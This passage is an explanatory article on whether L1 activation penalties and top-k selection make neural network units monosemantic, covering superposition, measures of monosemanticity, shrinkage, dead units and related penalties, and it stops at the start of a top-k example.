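# Sparsity penalties and top-k activation in training: do they produce single-concept neurons?

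## What is a single-concept unit, and how is one recognised?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through several layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A single-concept or *monosemantic* unit is a position in one of those lists whose number rises for one recognisable property of the input and for nothing else. Such units matter to interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because a person could label each unit once and then rely on the label. Many units in trained networks are not monosemantic, especially in language models. One proposed remedy is to train the network so that only a few activations are nonzero on any given input, in the hope that each of them then stands for one thing. Training can enforce this with a penalty on the total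 size of the activations (an L1 penalty) or with a rule that keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero (top-k selection). Both methods make activations sparse, but it is harder to tell whether they also make units monosemantic, partly because researchers have no agreed way of recognising a monosemantic unit.

### Units, features and concepts

A layer multiplies its input by a table of learned weights, adds a learned constant (the bias) to each result and then, in most designs, applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call each output coordinate of the multiply-and-add step a neuron, and its value on a given input its activation. A layer with *d* neurons therefore has *d*-dimensional activation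 vectors. "Unit" is another word for neuron, though its activation is usually measured after the nonlinearity.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "text in German" or "a curve facing left". People tend to call a feature a concept when they can name it. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but did not commit to any.

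The best-tested monosemantic units are curve detectors in image models, each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how another group used seven separate lines of evidence, across two papers, to establish that a handful of units really do detect curves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the opposite, a *polysemantic* unit. This neuron, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text.

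The number of concepts a unit responds to depends on how finely the concepts are divided. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one concept if the list of concepts contains "mammal" and two if it contains species. Even the standard example of a polysemantic image unit, which responds to cat heads, car fronts and paws, leaves a little room for doubt, because nobody can quite rule out some deep commonality between a paw and a car. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) therefore define monosemanticity only relative to a set of concepts fixed in advance at a stated level of detail. That seems right, but it does not remove the problem of polysemanticity, because a unit that responded to both Korean text and HTTP requests would be responding to unrelated things at any level of detail a person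 would choose.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for why a network would mix unrelated things in one unit starts from the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the features' directions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, so a network can represent more than *d* features only by using directions that overlap, which is called *superposition*.

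Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with colour. They represent red, green and blue with two numbers by giving red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Neither number stands for a single colour. The first, for example, rises with red and falls with green or blue. Different mixtures can also land on the same point. A dark red, at one third of full strength, and a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue are both at (1/3, 0). If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each point stands for only one mixture, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

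The same trade-off appears in networks small enough to check by hand. Suppose a network compresses two features into a single number, $x_1 - x_2$, using weights 1 and −1. It recovers the first feature as ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) and the second as ReLU($x_2 - x_1$). When only the first is present, at strength 0.8, the outputs are correct, 0.8 and 0. When both are present at 0.8, the compressed number is zero and so are both outputs. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on only one in ten thousand, so the network's average error is lower if it represents both features than if it represents only one. Without the ReLU the trade-off fails, because the second output would be −0.8 instead of 0 when only the first feature is present. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, whereas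 a ReLU model does so once the features are rare enough in the data.

Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse. The softmax paper uses "polysemanticity" for the observation that a unit responds to several features and "superposition" for the hypothesis about the cause. A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features that lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a layer of two units are at right angles, so there is no superposition, but the first unit responds to both because the features don't line up with the units.

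### Why features might line up with units

In a purely linear layer, there is no reason for individual units to match single concepts. If we rotate the layer's activation vectors and rotate the next layer's weights to compensate, the network's output is identical on every input, but each unit now carries a different blend of what the units carried before. In the toy model, the output depends on the weights only through $W^\top W$, and $(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top W$ for any rotation *O*. Training therefore does not favour one rotation over another, so no single coordinate has a special meaning.

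ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating a vector before applying ReLU can change the result, even if the rotation is undone afterwards. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the units of the feed-forward (MLP) layers have a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its results, does not. An L1 penalty also privileges the axes, because a sum of absolute values changes under rotation. The vector (1, 0) gives a penalty of 1, while the equally long (0.71, 0.71) gives about 1.4.

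A privileged basis encourages features to align with units but does not guarantee that they will. In the toy-model study, when the hidden layer had a ReLU, many units represented a single feature, while others in the same network represented several. The share of mixed units grew as features became rarer in the data, because rare features seldom occur together and so interfere less when they share a unit.

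### Sparse in which sense?

"Sparsity" can mean that features are rare in the data, and this rarity pushes networks towards superposition. The training methods impose a different kind, sparsity of the activations, which has two versions that should have separate names.

Sparsity can mean that few units are active on each input, or that each unit is active on few inputs. Researchers write the number of non-zero activations on an input as L0, and top-k selection caps it directly. For a given number of units, the average of L0 determines how often the average unit is active. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which a layer with 1,024 coordinates keeps 64 of them on each token (a word or a piece of one), so the average coordinate is active on 64/1,024 of tokens, or about 6 per cent. Individual coordinates can still differ widely from this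 average, since one can be active on every token while another is dead, meaning it never activates.

Neither version of sparsity measures how many concepts a unit represents. Zhang and Wang imagine a unit that activates on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, together about 0.01 per cent of tokens. This unit is very sparse but represents two concepts. A unit for "text in English", however, would be active on most of an English corpus and represent only one. Zhang and Wang therefore list monosemanticity and per-input sparsity as separate requirements, and note that a perfect match between units and concepts could still leave thousands of units active on a single input. They want few active units because a person cannot take in an explanation with a thousand terms, which is a good reason but has no bearing on what each term means.

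*Weight sparsity*, by contrast, means that most of the connections between units have zero weight. A unit may fire on every input or almost never, whether it has three incoming connections or is connected to everything. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, report separately on a penalty for activation sparsity and on sparsity of the model itself, which they tried as a way to reduce the computation that extra units require.

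It also matters where the constraint is applied. Top-k selection or an L1 penalty inside a model changes the model, which has to compute with the few activations the constraint leaves. A *sparse autoencoder* leaves the model unchanged. It is a second network, trained afterwards to reconstruct the first one's activation vectors from a few active units in a much wider hidden layer. These hidden units are usually called latents to distinguish them from the model's neurons. In a model with 512 neurons in its MLP layer, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity followed that latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Finding a single-concept latent is therefore no evidence that the model has a single-concept neuron. Takahashi and colleagues add that if an autoencoder has no latent for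 the Golden Gate Bridge, one cannot tell whether the autoencoder failed to find the concept or the model never represented it. Putting the constraint inside the model avoids that uncertainty, but produces a different model.

The hope behind all these methods dates back to at least 1996, when the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of image components that could rebuild any small patch of a natural photograph using only a few components at a time. Their method favoured sparsity and did not specify edges, but the components it produced were short oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the early visual cortex respond to. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies the same reasoning to language models. If each input contains only a few of the many features that a model represents, then searching for directions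 that rebuild each activation vector from a few active elements may find those features.

### Measures that start from known features or labels

To say whether that hope is fulfilled, one needs a way to count a unit's concepts. This is easiest in toy models, where the experimenter builds the data out of known features. Jermyn and colleagues present the features to the network one at a time, each at unit strength, and compute for every unit

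$$r = \frac{\max_j h(F_j)}{\delta + \sum_j \max(0, h(F_j))}$$

where $h(F_j)$ is the unit's activation when only feature *j* is present and δ is a tiny number (10⁻¹⁰) that prevents division by zero. In words, r is the response to the strongest feature divided by the sum of the positive responses to all features. A unit that responds 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 to three features and not at all to the rest has r = 1.0/(1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. They call a unit monosemantic when r exceeds 0.999, so that all its other responses together come to about a thousandth of the strongest. They admit that the exact cut-off is arbitrary.

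The ratio is strict, but very different units can get the same score. A unit that responds equally to two features has r = 0.5, and so does one that responds 1.0 to a single feature and 0.002 to each of five hundred others. Most people would call the first polysemantic and the second a slightly noisy detector. A dead unit gets r = 0, lower than any active unit that mixes features. The test also presents features one at a time, so it cannot show how a unit responds to combinations. For example, a ReLU unit with a bias of −1 and effective weights of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.8 on three features outputs 0.5, 0 and 0 when each occurs alone, which makes r practically 1. But when the second and third occur together, the unit outputs 0.6, more than the first feature produces alone. The larger limitation is that nobody has the list of features in a real model.

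For image classifiers, labelled classes can stand in for that list. The usual class-selectivity index takes a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, subtracts its mean activation over all the other classes, and divides by the sum of the two. It runs from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Averaging over the other classes can hide strong responses to a few of them. If there are a thousand classes and the unit with responses of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 doesn't respond to the remaining 997, its mean over the other 999 is about 0.001 and its index is 0.998, compared with 0.5 on the previous measure. The index can also be too low. Fur is a single concept that many animal classes share, so a perfect fur detector would be rated unselective.

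Language models have no classes, so some researchers use the vocabulary instead. To compute *token entropy*, Takahashi and colleagues add up a unit's activation on every occurrence of each token in a corpus, scale the totals to sum to one, and take the entropy of the resulting distribution, $-\sum_d p_d \log p_d$. With natural logarithms, a unit that fires on only one token has entropy 0, a unit that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has ln 8, about 2.1, and the maximum for a vocabulary of 32,000 is about 10.4. Their formula divides each token's total by the length of the corpus rather than by the number of times the token occurs, so common tokens weigh more than rare ones.

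Low token entropy means that a unit fires mainly on a few tokens, which is not the same as having one concept. A unit that fires equally on one token from "Socrates" and one from "Los Angeles" scores 0.69, close to the minimum. A unit for German text has one concept but scores high, because it fires on thousands of different tokens. Words with several senses complicate matters further. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that detect a particular word form in GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, and classed 67.3 per cent of them as insensitive to the word's sense and only 0.1 per cent as selective for it. Whether a neuron that fires on "bank" in both senses has one concept or two is again a question of granularity, which a token count cannot settle.

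Takahashi and colleagues supplement token entropy with a semantic version, which helps with synonyms. They take the tokens with the highest average activation for a unit, compute the similarity between each pair of token embeddings, sort the similarities into bins and calculate the entropy over the bins. This entropy depends on how much the similarities vary, not how high they are. The similarities for a long list of about equally unrelated tokens would therefore fall mostly into one bin, and the list could be scored as coherent. The measure also discards every token whose average activation is below a threshold.

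### Judgement by examples, and what weak activations hide

The most natural test is to run a large body of text or images through the model, collect the inputs that activate the unit most, and look at what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they opened with dates and described events. Among sentences from novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and coats. Any one of these sets alone would have persuaded a reader that the neuron had a clear meaning.

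Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in the top ten sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, compared with 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. The neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four datasets. Random directions in activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 27 of 33 cases. This may be unsurprising, since BERT's final hidden state is close to the kind of representation whose axes have little special significance. The greater concern for users of the method is that each set of examples looked convincing on its own.

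Changing the dataset can expose the problem, and so can looking further down the list. For the unit that responds 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the three features might be Korean text, citations and HTTP requests. We assume that each occurs alone on a thousand inputs, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the unit's response is proportional to the strength.

| Activation of the unit | Korean text | Citations | HTTP requests | Share that is Korean |
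|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

Two thirds of the inputs that activate the unit contain no Korean. Someone who reads only the top twenty examples, or even the top four hundred, would still label it "Korean text", because those examples are all Korean.

Bricken and colleagues measured the same gradient in a real unit, their Arabic-script latent, which is among the cleanest they describe. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens and 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active, but that share rises from 25 per cent where the latent is barely active to 98 per cent where its activation exceeds 5. They write that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when only the top examples are studied, a weakness they also saw in their group's earlier work. To address this, they divided each unit's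 range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. An annotator who did not know which units were neurons and which were latents then scored each interval separately. This method is slow, and it yielded scores for 162 neurons and latents.

A larger activation generally moves the model's output more, so an interpretation that is right for the strongest activations is right where it matters most. But weaker activations can still make up much of what a unit passes on to the next layer. In the table above, Korean text supplies half of the unit's total activation, and the other two features together supply the other half. Activations below 0.5, including the weaker Korean ones, make up about 62 per cent of the total.

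Some automated scores also judge units by their top examples. *DUNE* (2026), a study of polysemantic units in image models, computes two of its scores from each unit's 30 most activating examples. The clarity score is the average similarity among these examples, and the polysemanticity score splits them into two clusters and measures how far apart the clusters are. The Korean unit, or its counterpart in an image model, would do very well on both. Such scores also depend on the second model used to compute the similarities. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor an embedding model.

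### Automated interpretability scores

Reading examples by hand does not scale to thousands of units, so a language model can do it instead. Usually, the model reads text that activates a unit and writes a description, such as "Arabic script". A language model given only that description then predicts where the unit will activate in new text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude for both steps and computed a rank correlation over 540 predictions per unit (60 examples of nine tokens each), with half of the examples drawn from across the unit's range of activation. This sampling matters because an earlier version of the method scored descriptions on a mixture of top examples and random text, which, for a unit that almost never activates, only tests whether the predictions separate large activations from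 zero.

The choice of test text alone can decide the outcome. Zhang and Wang illustrate this with their Socrates and Los Angeles unit. If the unit is active on one token in ten thousand and the test uses 540 random tokens, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the unit never activates in the test. A description that mentions only Socrates would then match the unit's activity on every token, but so would an unrelated description, such as one that mentions only penguins. Drawing test examples from text where the unit does activate avoids this problem, but the resulting mixture is unlike ordinary text.

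Descriptions can also be too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the examples of "animals" for a neuron that activates only on dogs and "black cat" for a neuron that activates on all cats. A score may penalise one error but not the other, depending on how it weighs false alarms against misses. Even perfect scoring would not ensure that a well-described unit has only one concept. The same paper notes that a popular model of a polysemantic neuron is an "or" of different concepts, and the procedure allows descriptions that contain "or". "Mentions of Socrates or of Los Angeles" would almost perfectly predict the activations of a unit that responds to both, so the unit would score highly for interpretability despite having two concepts.

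## How does an L1 penalty make activations sparse?

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network does its task. For a language model this is usually the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. For a sparse autoencoder it is the squared difference between an activation vector and its reconstruction. An L1 penalty adds a second cost:

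$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of unit *i* on an input, and λ sets the weight of total activation relative to the task loss.

Researchers usually care about L0, the number of non-zero activations, rather than L1, the sum of their absolute values. But L0 stays the same when an activation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so it gives training no gradient to follow. L1 does fall, so training can use it as a substitute. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trace the L1 penalty's unwanted biases to this substitution.

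### The pull toward zero

Suppose that training could adjust an activation *h* directly, with λ = 0.2, a step size of 0.1 and no gradient from the task loss. The L1 penalty, λ|h|, has slope λ for any positive *h*, so each step subtracts 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, whether *h* is 5 or 0.05. An activation of 0.5 therefore reaches zero after 25 steps. An L2 penalty, (λ/2)h², has slope λh, which shrinks with *h*. Each step removes 2 per cent of the remaining activation, so 0.5 falls to about 0.30 after 25 steps and 0.07 after 100, but never reaches zero.

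Training changes activations indirectly, by changing weights and biases. When a ReLU unit is active, its output is $w \cdot x + b$, and the penalty's part of each step lowers *b* by 0.02 and *w* by 0.02*x*. When the unit is inactive, the penalty has no effect on it. The ReLU also makes exact zeros easy to reach, because the output is zero for every negative value of $w \cdot x + b$. Without it, fixed steps of 0.02 would move a small activation back and forth across zero.

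Some activation functions almost never output an exact zero. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) compared ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function common in recent models. They used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 units in each feed-forward layer, trained without any penalty. On each token, an average of 911 units per layer were non-zero with ReLU, compared with all 5,632 with SiLU.

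### The soft threshold and shrinkage

The task loss usually does resist. In the simplest case, a unit would take the value *a* if only the task mattered, and the task loss grows with the square of the distance from *a*. We then want the *h* at or above zero that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h - a)^2 + \lambda |h|$$

For positive *h* the slope is $h - a + \lambda$, which is zero at $h = a - \lambda$. If *a* is smaller than λ, that point is negative, so the best allowed value is 0. The solution is therefore $h = \max(0, a - \lambda)$, called the soft threshold. With λ = 0.2, a = 1 gives 0.8 and a = 0.15 gives 0. The L2 penalty would give a/(1 + λ), or 0.83 and 0.125, which shrinks both values but makes neither zero.

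*Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) points out that the soft threshold has the same form as a ReLU with a bias of −λ. A unit can therefore apply the threshold through its bias, so the network does not have to solve a minimisation problem for each input. The threshold treats weak activations the same way whatever their cause. A value of 0.15 might be interference from another feature with an overlapping direction, which is worth removing, or a weak but real occurrence of the unit's own feature.

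The subtraction that removes weak activations also makes strong ones too small, so the activation that should be 1 comes out as 0.8. This is called *shrinkage*, and its size depends on how the loss is written. If we average the squared error over *d* coordinates and call the penalty's coefficient *c*, we minimise $(h - g)^2/d + ch$ for a true activation *g*, and the minimum is at $h = g - cd/2$. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) credits this formula to Wright and Sharkey.

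Subtracting a constant λ from every response reduces weak responses proportionally more than strong ones, which can bring a unit closer to monosemanticity. Take a unit whose responses to three features would be 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 without the penalty. With λ = 0.2 they become 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, and the strongest response rises from 50 to 57 per cent of the total. With λ = 0.5 only the first stays above zero. But if the unit responds equally strongly to two features, no value of λ removes one response and keeps the other, because both fall by the same amount.

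*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measures shrinkage by refitting. For each input, the procedure holds the decoder (the weights that turn latents back into an activation vector) fixed and adjusts only the non-zero activations to give the best reconstruction. Refitting made activations larger on average in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, as one would expect if the penalty had shrunk them, but not in autoencoders that used top-k selection, which needs no penalty. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. Refitting raised the L1 autoencoder's activations by 22.5 per cent and closed 91 per cent of its reconstruction gap, but changed the top-k autoencoder's activations by only −0.05 per cent.

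In sparse autoencoders trained on language models, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the reconstructed vectors were systematically too short, especially at higher λ. Scaling up the activations after training does not fully fix the problem, because the penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn worse directions. To address this, they proposed the gated autoencoder, which applies the penalty only to the decision about which latents are active.

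### Why the penalty favours alignment with units

An L1 penalty also favors activation vectors that lie along the axes, and this effect grows with the number of units. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have length 1, but their L1 norms, the sums of their absolute values, are 1 and 2. In *n* dimensions, a vector of length 1 has an L1 norm between 1, when only one unit is active, and √n, when all units are equally active.

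Suppose a linear layer of four units represents four features as orthogonal directions. One arrangement gives each feature its own unit. Another spreads each feature over all four units, with directions such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The task loss is the same for both, since the next layer can undo the rotation. But when one feature is present at strength 1, the L1 penalty is λ in the first arrangement and 2λ in the second. An L2 penalty would be the same for both, because rotation preserves length.

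The argument relies on features occurring separately. If the first two features are both present, the spread-out arrangement produces the sum of their directions, (1, 1, 0, 0). The aligned arrangement produces the same vector, so the penalty on that input is the same for both. If the two features always occurred together, the arrangement with the lowest penalty would give the pair a single unit, with an activation of 1.41 instead of two activations of 1. The penalty is also computed separately for each input and then summed, so it is the same whether one unit responds to Korean text on one input and to HTTP requests on another, or a different unit responds to each. An L1 penalty directly favours few active units on each input, and any tendency towards one concept per unit has to come from how this pressure interacts with the data and the task.

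### The scale loophole

Rescaling weights can also reduce the penalty without making activations sparser. If we halve a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias, its activation halves on every input. If we then double its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function as before, but the unit's share of the penalty is half as large. For example, an activation of 0.8 with an outgoing weight of 1 adds 0.8λ to the loss. An activation of 0.008 with an outgoing weight of 100 has the same effect on the next layer but adds only 0.008λ, even though it is still not zero. Because this rescaling lowers the loss, training will tend to produce it unless something prevents it.

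In a sparse autoencoder, the usual remedy is to fix the length of each latent's outgoing weight vector at 1. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* already recommended this in 2013, and Bricken and colleagues did it too. The April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an alternative that leaves the lengths free but multiplies each activation by the length of its outgoing vector before adding it to the penalty:

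$$\lambda \sum_i |h_i| \, \lVert W_i \rVert_2$$

Halving $h_i$ and doubling $W_i$ leaves this product unchanged, so rescaling them this way no longer lowers the penalty. Anthropic's researchers believed this was their most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*, though they had not tested every change separately.

In a language model trained with an L1 penalty, weight decay can limit how far the model lowers the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging their outgoing weights to compensate. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, which has roughly the effect of a penalty proportional to their squares. If we divide an activation by *c* and multiply its outgoing weights by *c*, the L1 penalty falls in proportion to 1/*c* while the penalty on the outgoing weights grows as *c*², so beyond some value of *c* further rescaling raises the total. The model can still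 rescale up to that point, so the effective strength of the L1 penalty depends on the amount of weight decay as well as on λ. Cetin and colleagues trained all their models with weight decay.

Weight penalties can also have strong effects. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added an L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder weights of sparse autoencoders. They also fixed the decoder vectors at length 1, which made the decoder part of the penalty constant, so only the encoder part could affect training. In a top-k autoencoder for a small language model, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived. The survivors that received a valid description had about the same automated interpretability scores as latents trained without the weight penalty. However, 115 of 300 sampled survivors received no valid description, compared with none of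 300 without the penalty, so the scores alone overstate how interpretable the survivors were.

### Choosing λ

Raising λ makes activations sparser but reduces task performance, and no value is inherently correct. Anthropic's update gives figures for autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. The last column measures how much of the language model's performance remains when the reconstructions replace its real activations.

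| λ | Average active latents (L0) | Normalised squared error | Cross-entropy loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |

Losses at different values of λ cannot be compared, because λ is part of the loss. Anthropic's researchers therefore used their judgement to choose the values that produced the most useful features for their later analyses. Jermyn and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in networks trained on a task of their own. Too strong a penalty hurts task performance, while too weak a penalty leaves more polysemantic units.

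The same value of λ does not carry over from one model to another. If every activation vector becomes twice as long, the squared error grows fourfold while the L1 sum only doubles, so the same λ has half the relative effect. To make λ comparable across models, Anthropic's researchers rescale each dataset so that the average vector length is √n, where *n* is the number of coordinates. Even then, λ controls L0 only loosely. They report cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 sum by less than 1 per cent but reduced L0 by 30 per cent.

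### How units die

If a ReLU unit's pre-activation is well below zero on every input, the unit always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't change that. Neither the task loss nor the L1 penalty then gives it any gradient, so it stays dead unless earlier layers change enough to push its pre-activation above zero again.

The penalty is most likely to kill units early in training. Before a unit becomes useful, the task loss does little to keep it active, while the penalty pushes it down every time it activates. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 describes a constant struggle to stop the penalty from killing latents in sparse autoencoders before they find a useful direction. Units also die inside language models. With the coefficient that Cetin and colleagues recommend, more than 30 per cent of units were dead on average across layers, and most of them died within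 roughly the first thousand training steps. Cetin and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it was inactive for a whole step of about a million tokens.

One way to limit dead latents is to introduce the penalty gradually. In Anthropic's April recipe, λ rises from zero to its final value over the first 5 per cent of training, and less than 1 per cent of latents are dead at the end. Starting with many active latents may also help. A later recipe in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread begins with roughly 10,000 latents active on each input.

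Cetin and colleagues tried a longer delay, training for 5,000 steps without the penalty and then raising it steadily over the next 5,000. Hardly any units died, but the number of active units rose during training to 108 per token, compared with 29 under the standard recipe, even though the final penalty coefficient was fifteen times larger. Their other method, which worked better, was to mix a little random noise into the incoming weights of dead units after every step. This almost eliminated dead units while keeping the average at 29 active units per token.

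### Related penalties

Several other penalties change how heavily weak and strong activations are penalised. Anthropic's February update describes one designed to avoid shrinkage, $(A/B)\tanh(Bh)$. Its slope is *A* for activations near zero, like an L1 penalty's, but approaches zero for strong activations. Autoencoders trained with it achieved a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more latents were also active on a large share of inputs, more than 10 per cent in the most extreme cases. The researchers could not correct this or fully explain it.

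The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty* sets a target for how active each unit should be on average. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, describes its use with units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If $\bar h_j$ is unit *j*'s mean activation over a batch of inputs and ρ is the target, such as 0.05, the cost is

$$\sum_j \left[ \rho \log \frac{\rho}{\bar h_j} + (1-\rho) \log \frac{1-\rho}{1-\bar h_j} \right]$$

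This penalty is zero when every unit's mean activation equals ρ and grows as a mean moves away from ρ in either direction, so unlike L1 it pushes nearly dead units back up. But it constrains only the mean, so with ρ = 0.05, a unit that outputs 0.05 on every input meets the target without being sparse. A shared target also suits some concepts badly. In Bricken and colleagues' data, a perfect detector of Arabic script with outputs of 0 and 1 would have a mean of only 0.0013. A target of 0.05 would push that unit to respond to inputs without Arabic script as well.

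The *Hoyer ratio*, named after Patrik Hoyer, divides the L1 norm by the vector's length:

$$\frac{\lVert h \rVert_1}{\lVert h \rVert_2} = \frac{\sum_i |h_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and 2 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), as before, but halving every activation leaves it unchanged. Training therefore can't lower the ratio by shrinking a whole layer's activations, and the ratio measures only how unevenly they are distributed. Reducing it makes small activations smaller and large ones larger. For the vector (1, 0.2), the threshold between small and large is the squared L2 norm divided by the L1 norm, 1.04/1.2 or about 0.87, so the first activation rises and the second falls. The ratio is undefined when every activation is zero, so in practice the denominator needs a small constant.

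*Decorrelation* penalties discourage units from carrying the same information. If $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between units *i* and *j* over a batch, a typical penalty is $\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$. An *orthogonality* penalty applies the same idea to weights, for example with $\lVert W^\top W - I \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $W^\top W - I$. This sum is zero when the columns of *W* have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, which is impossible if there are more columns than dimensions.

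Neither penalty requires sparse activations, and neither favours single-concept units by itself. The earlier example of two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) satisfies both penalties if the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and the directions have length 1, yet each unit mixes both features. These penalties can reduce duplication, but something else has to align each unit with a single feature. Jedryszek and Crook measured the overlap between decoder vectors without penalising it directly. Their L2 weight penalty lowered the average overlap among surviving latents from 0.035 to 0.028 when 320 were active per input, but barely changed it when 40 were active (from 0.043 to 0.042).

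### L1 training for speed

Sparse activations also save computation, because a model can skip the weights attached to a unit whose activation is zero. Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, trained language models with an L1 penalty for this purpose and wrote software that skips those weights on ordinary graphics processors. Their penalty averages absolute activations over units, tokens and layers instead of summing them, so their coefficients look much smaller than those used for autoencoders.

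With a coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the model with 1.5 billion parameters used an average of 29 of the 5,632 units in each layer per token, or about 0.5 per cent. Compared with a ReLU model trained without the penalty, its cross-entropy rose 1.9 per cent, from 2.255 to 2.297, and its average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 46.4 to 46.2 per cent, but it processed text about 18 per cent faster. The SiLU version had a slightly lower cross-entropy than the ReLU baseline, at 2.240. Results were similar for models from 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, though the average number of active units fell from 39 to 24 as model size increased.

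The penalty can easily be set too high. In one comparison by Cetin and colleagues, accuracy fell from 46.4 to 44.8 per cent at a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵, although they write that task performance hardly drops for coefficients up to that value. At 10⁻⁴, an average of less than one unit per layer was active per token, but a few tokens still activated several hundred.

Cetin and colleagues also examined which tokens activate the most units. Fragments of web addresses and contractions such as "doesn" activated few, while words that carry more information about a passage, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated many. They did not test what individual units respond to. Their models therefore show that activations can be extremely sparse with only a small increase in loss, but not whether any of the 29 active units represents a single concept.

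## How does top-k selection work, and how does it differ from a penalty?

With an L1 penalty, the number of active units depends on the balance between λ and the task loss. Top-k selection fixes that number in advance. The layer computes its activations as usual, keeps the k largest on each input and sets the rest to zero. If $\tau_k(x)$ is the k-th largest entry of the vector *x*, the output in the notation of Takahashi and colleagues is

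$$y_i = \begin{cases} f(x_i) & \text{if } x_i \ge \tau_k(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *f* is an ordinary nonlinear function such as ReLU.

### One step forward and one step back

Suppose a layer has four units with activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6) and k = 2. Top-k selection keeps the two largest activations, 0.9 and 0.7, and sets the others to zero, so the output is (0.9, 0, 0.7, 0).

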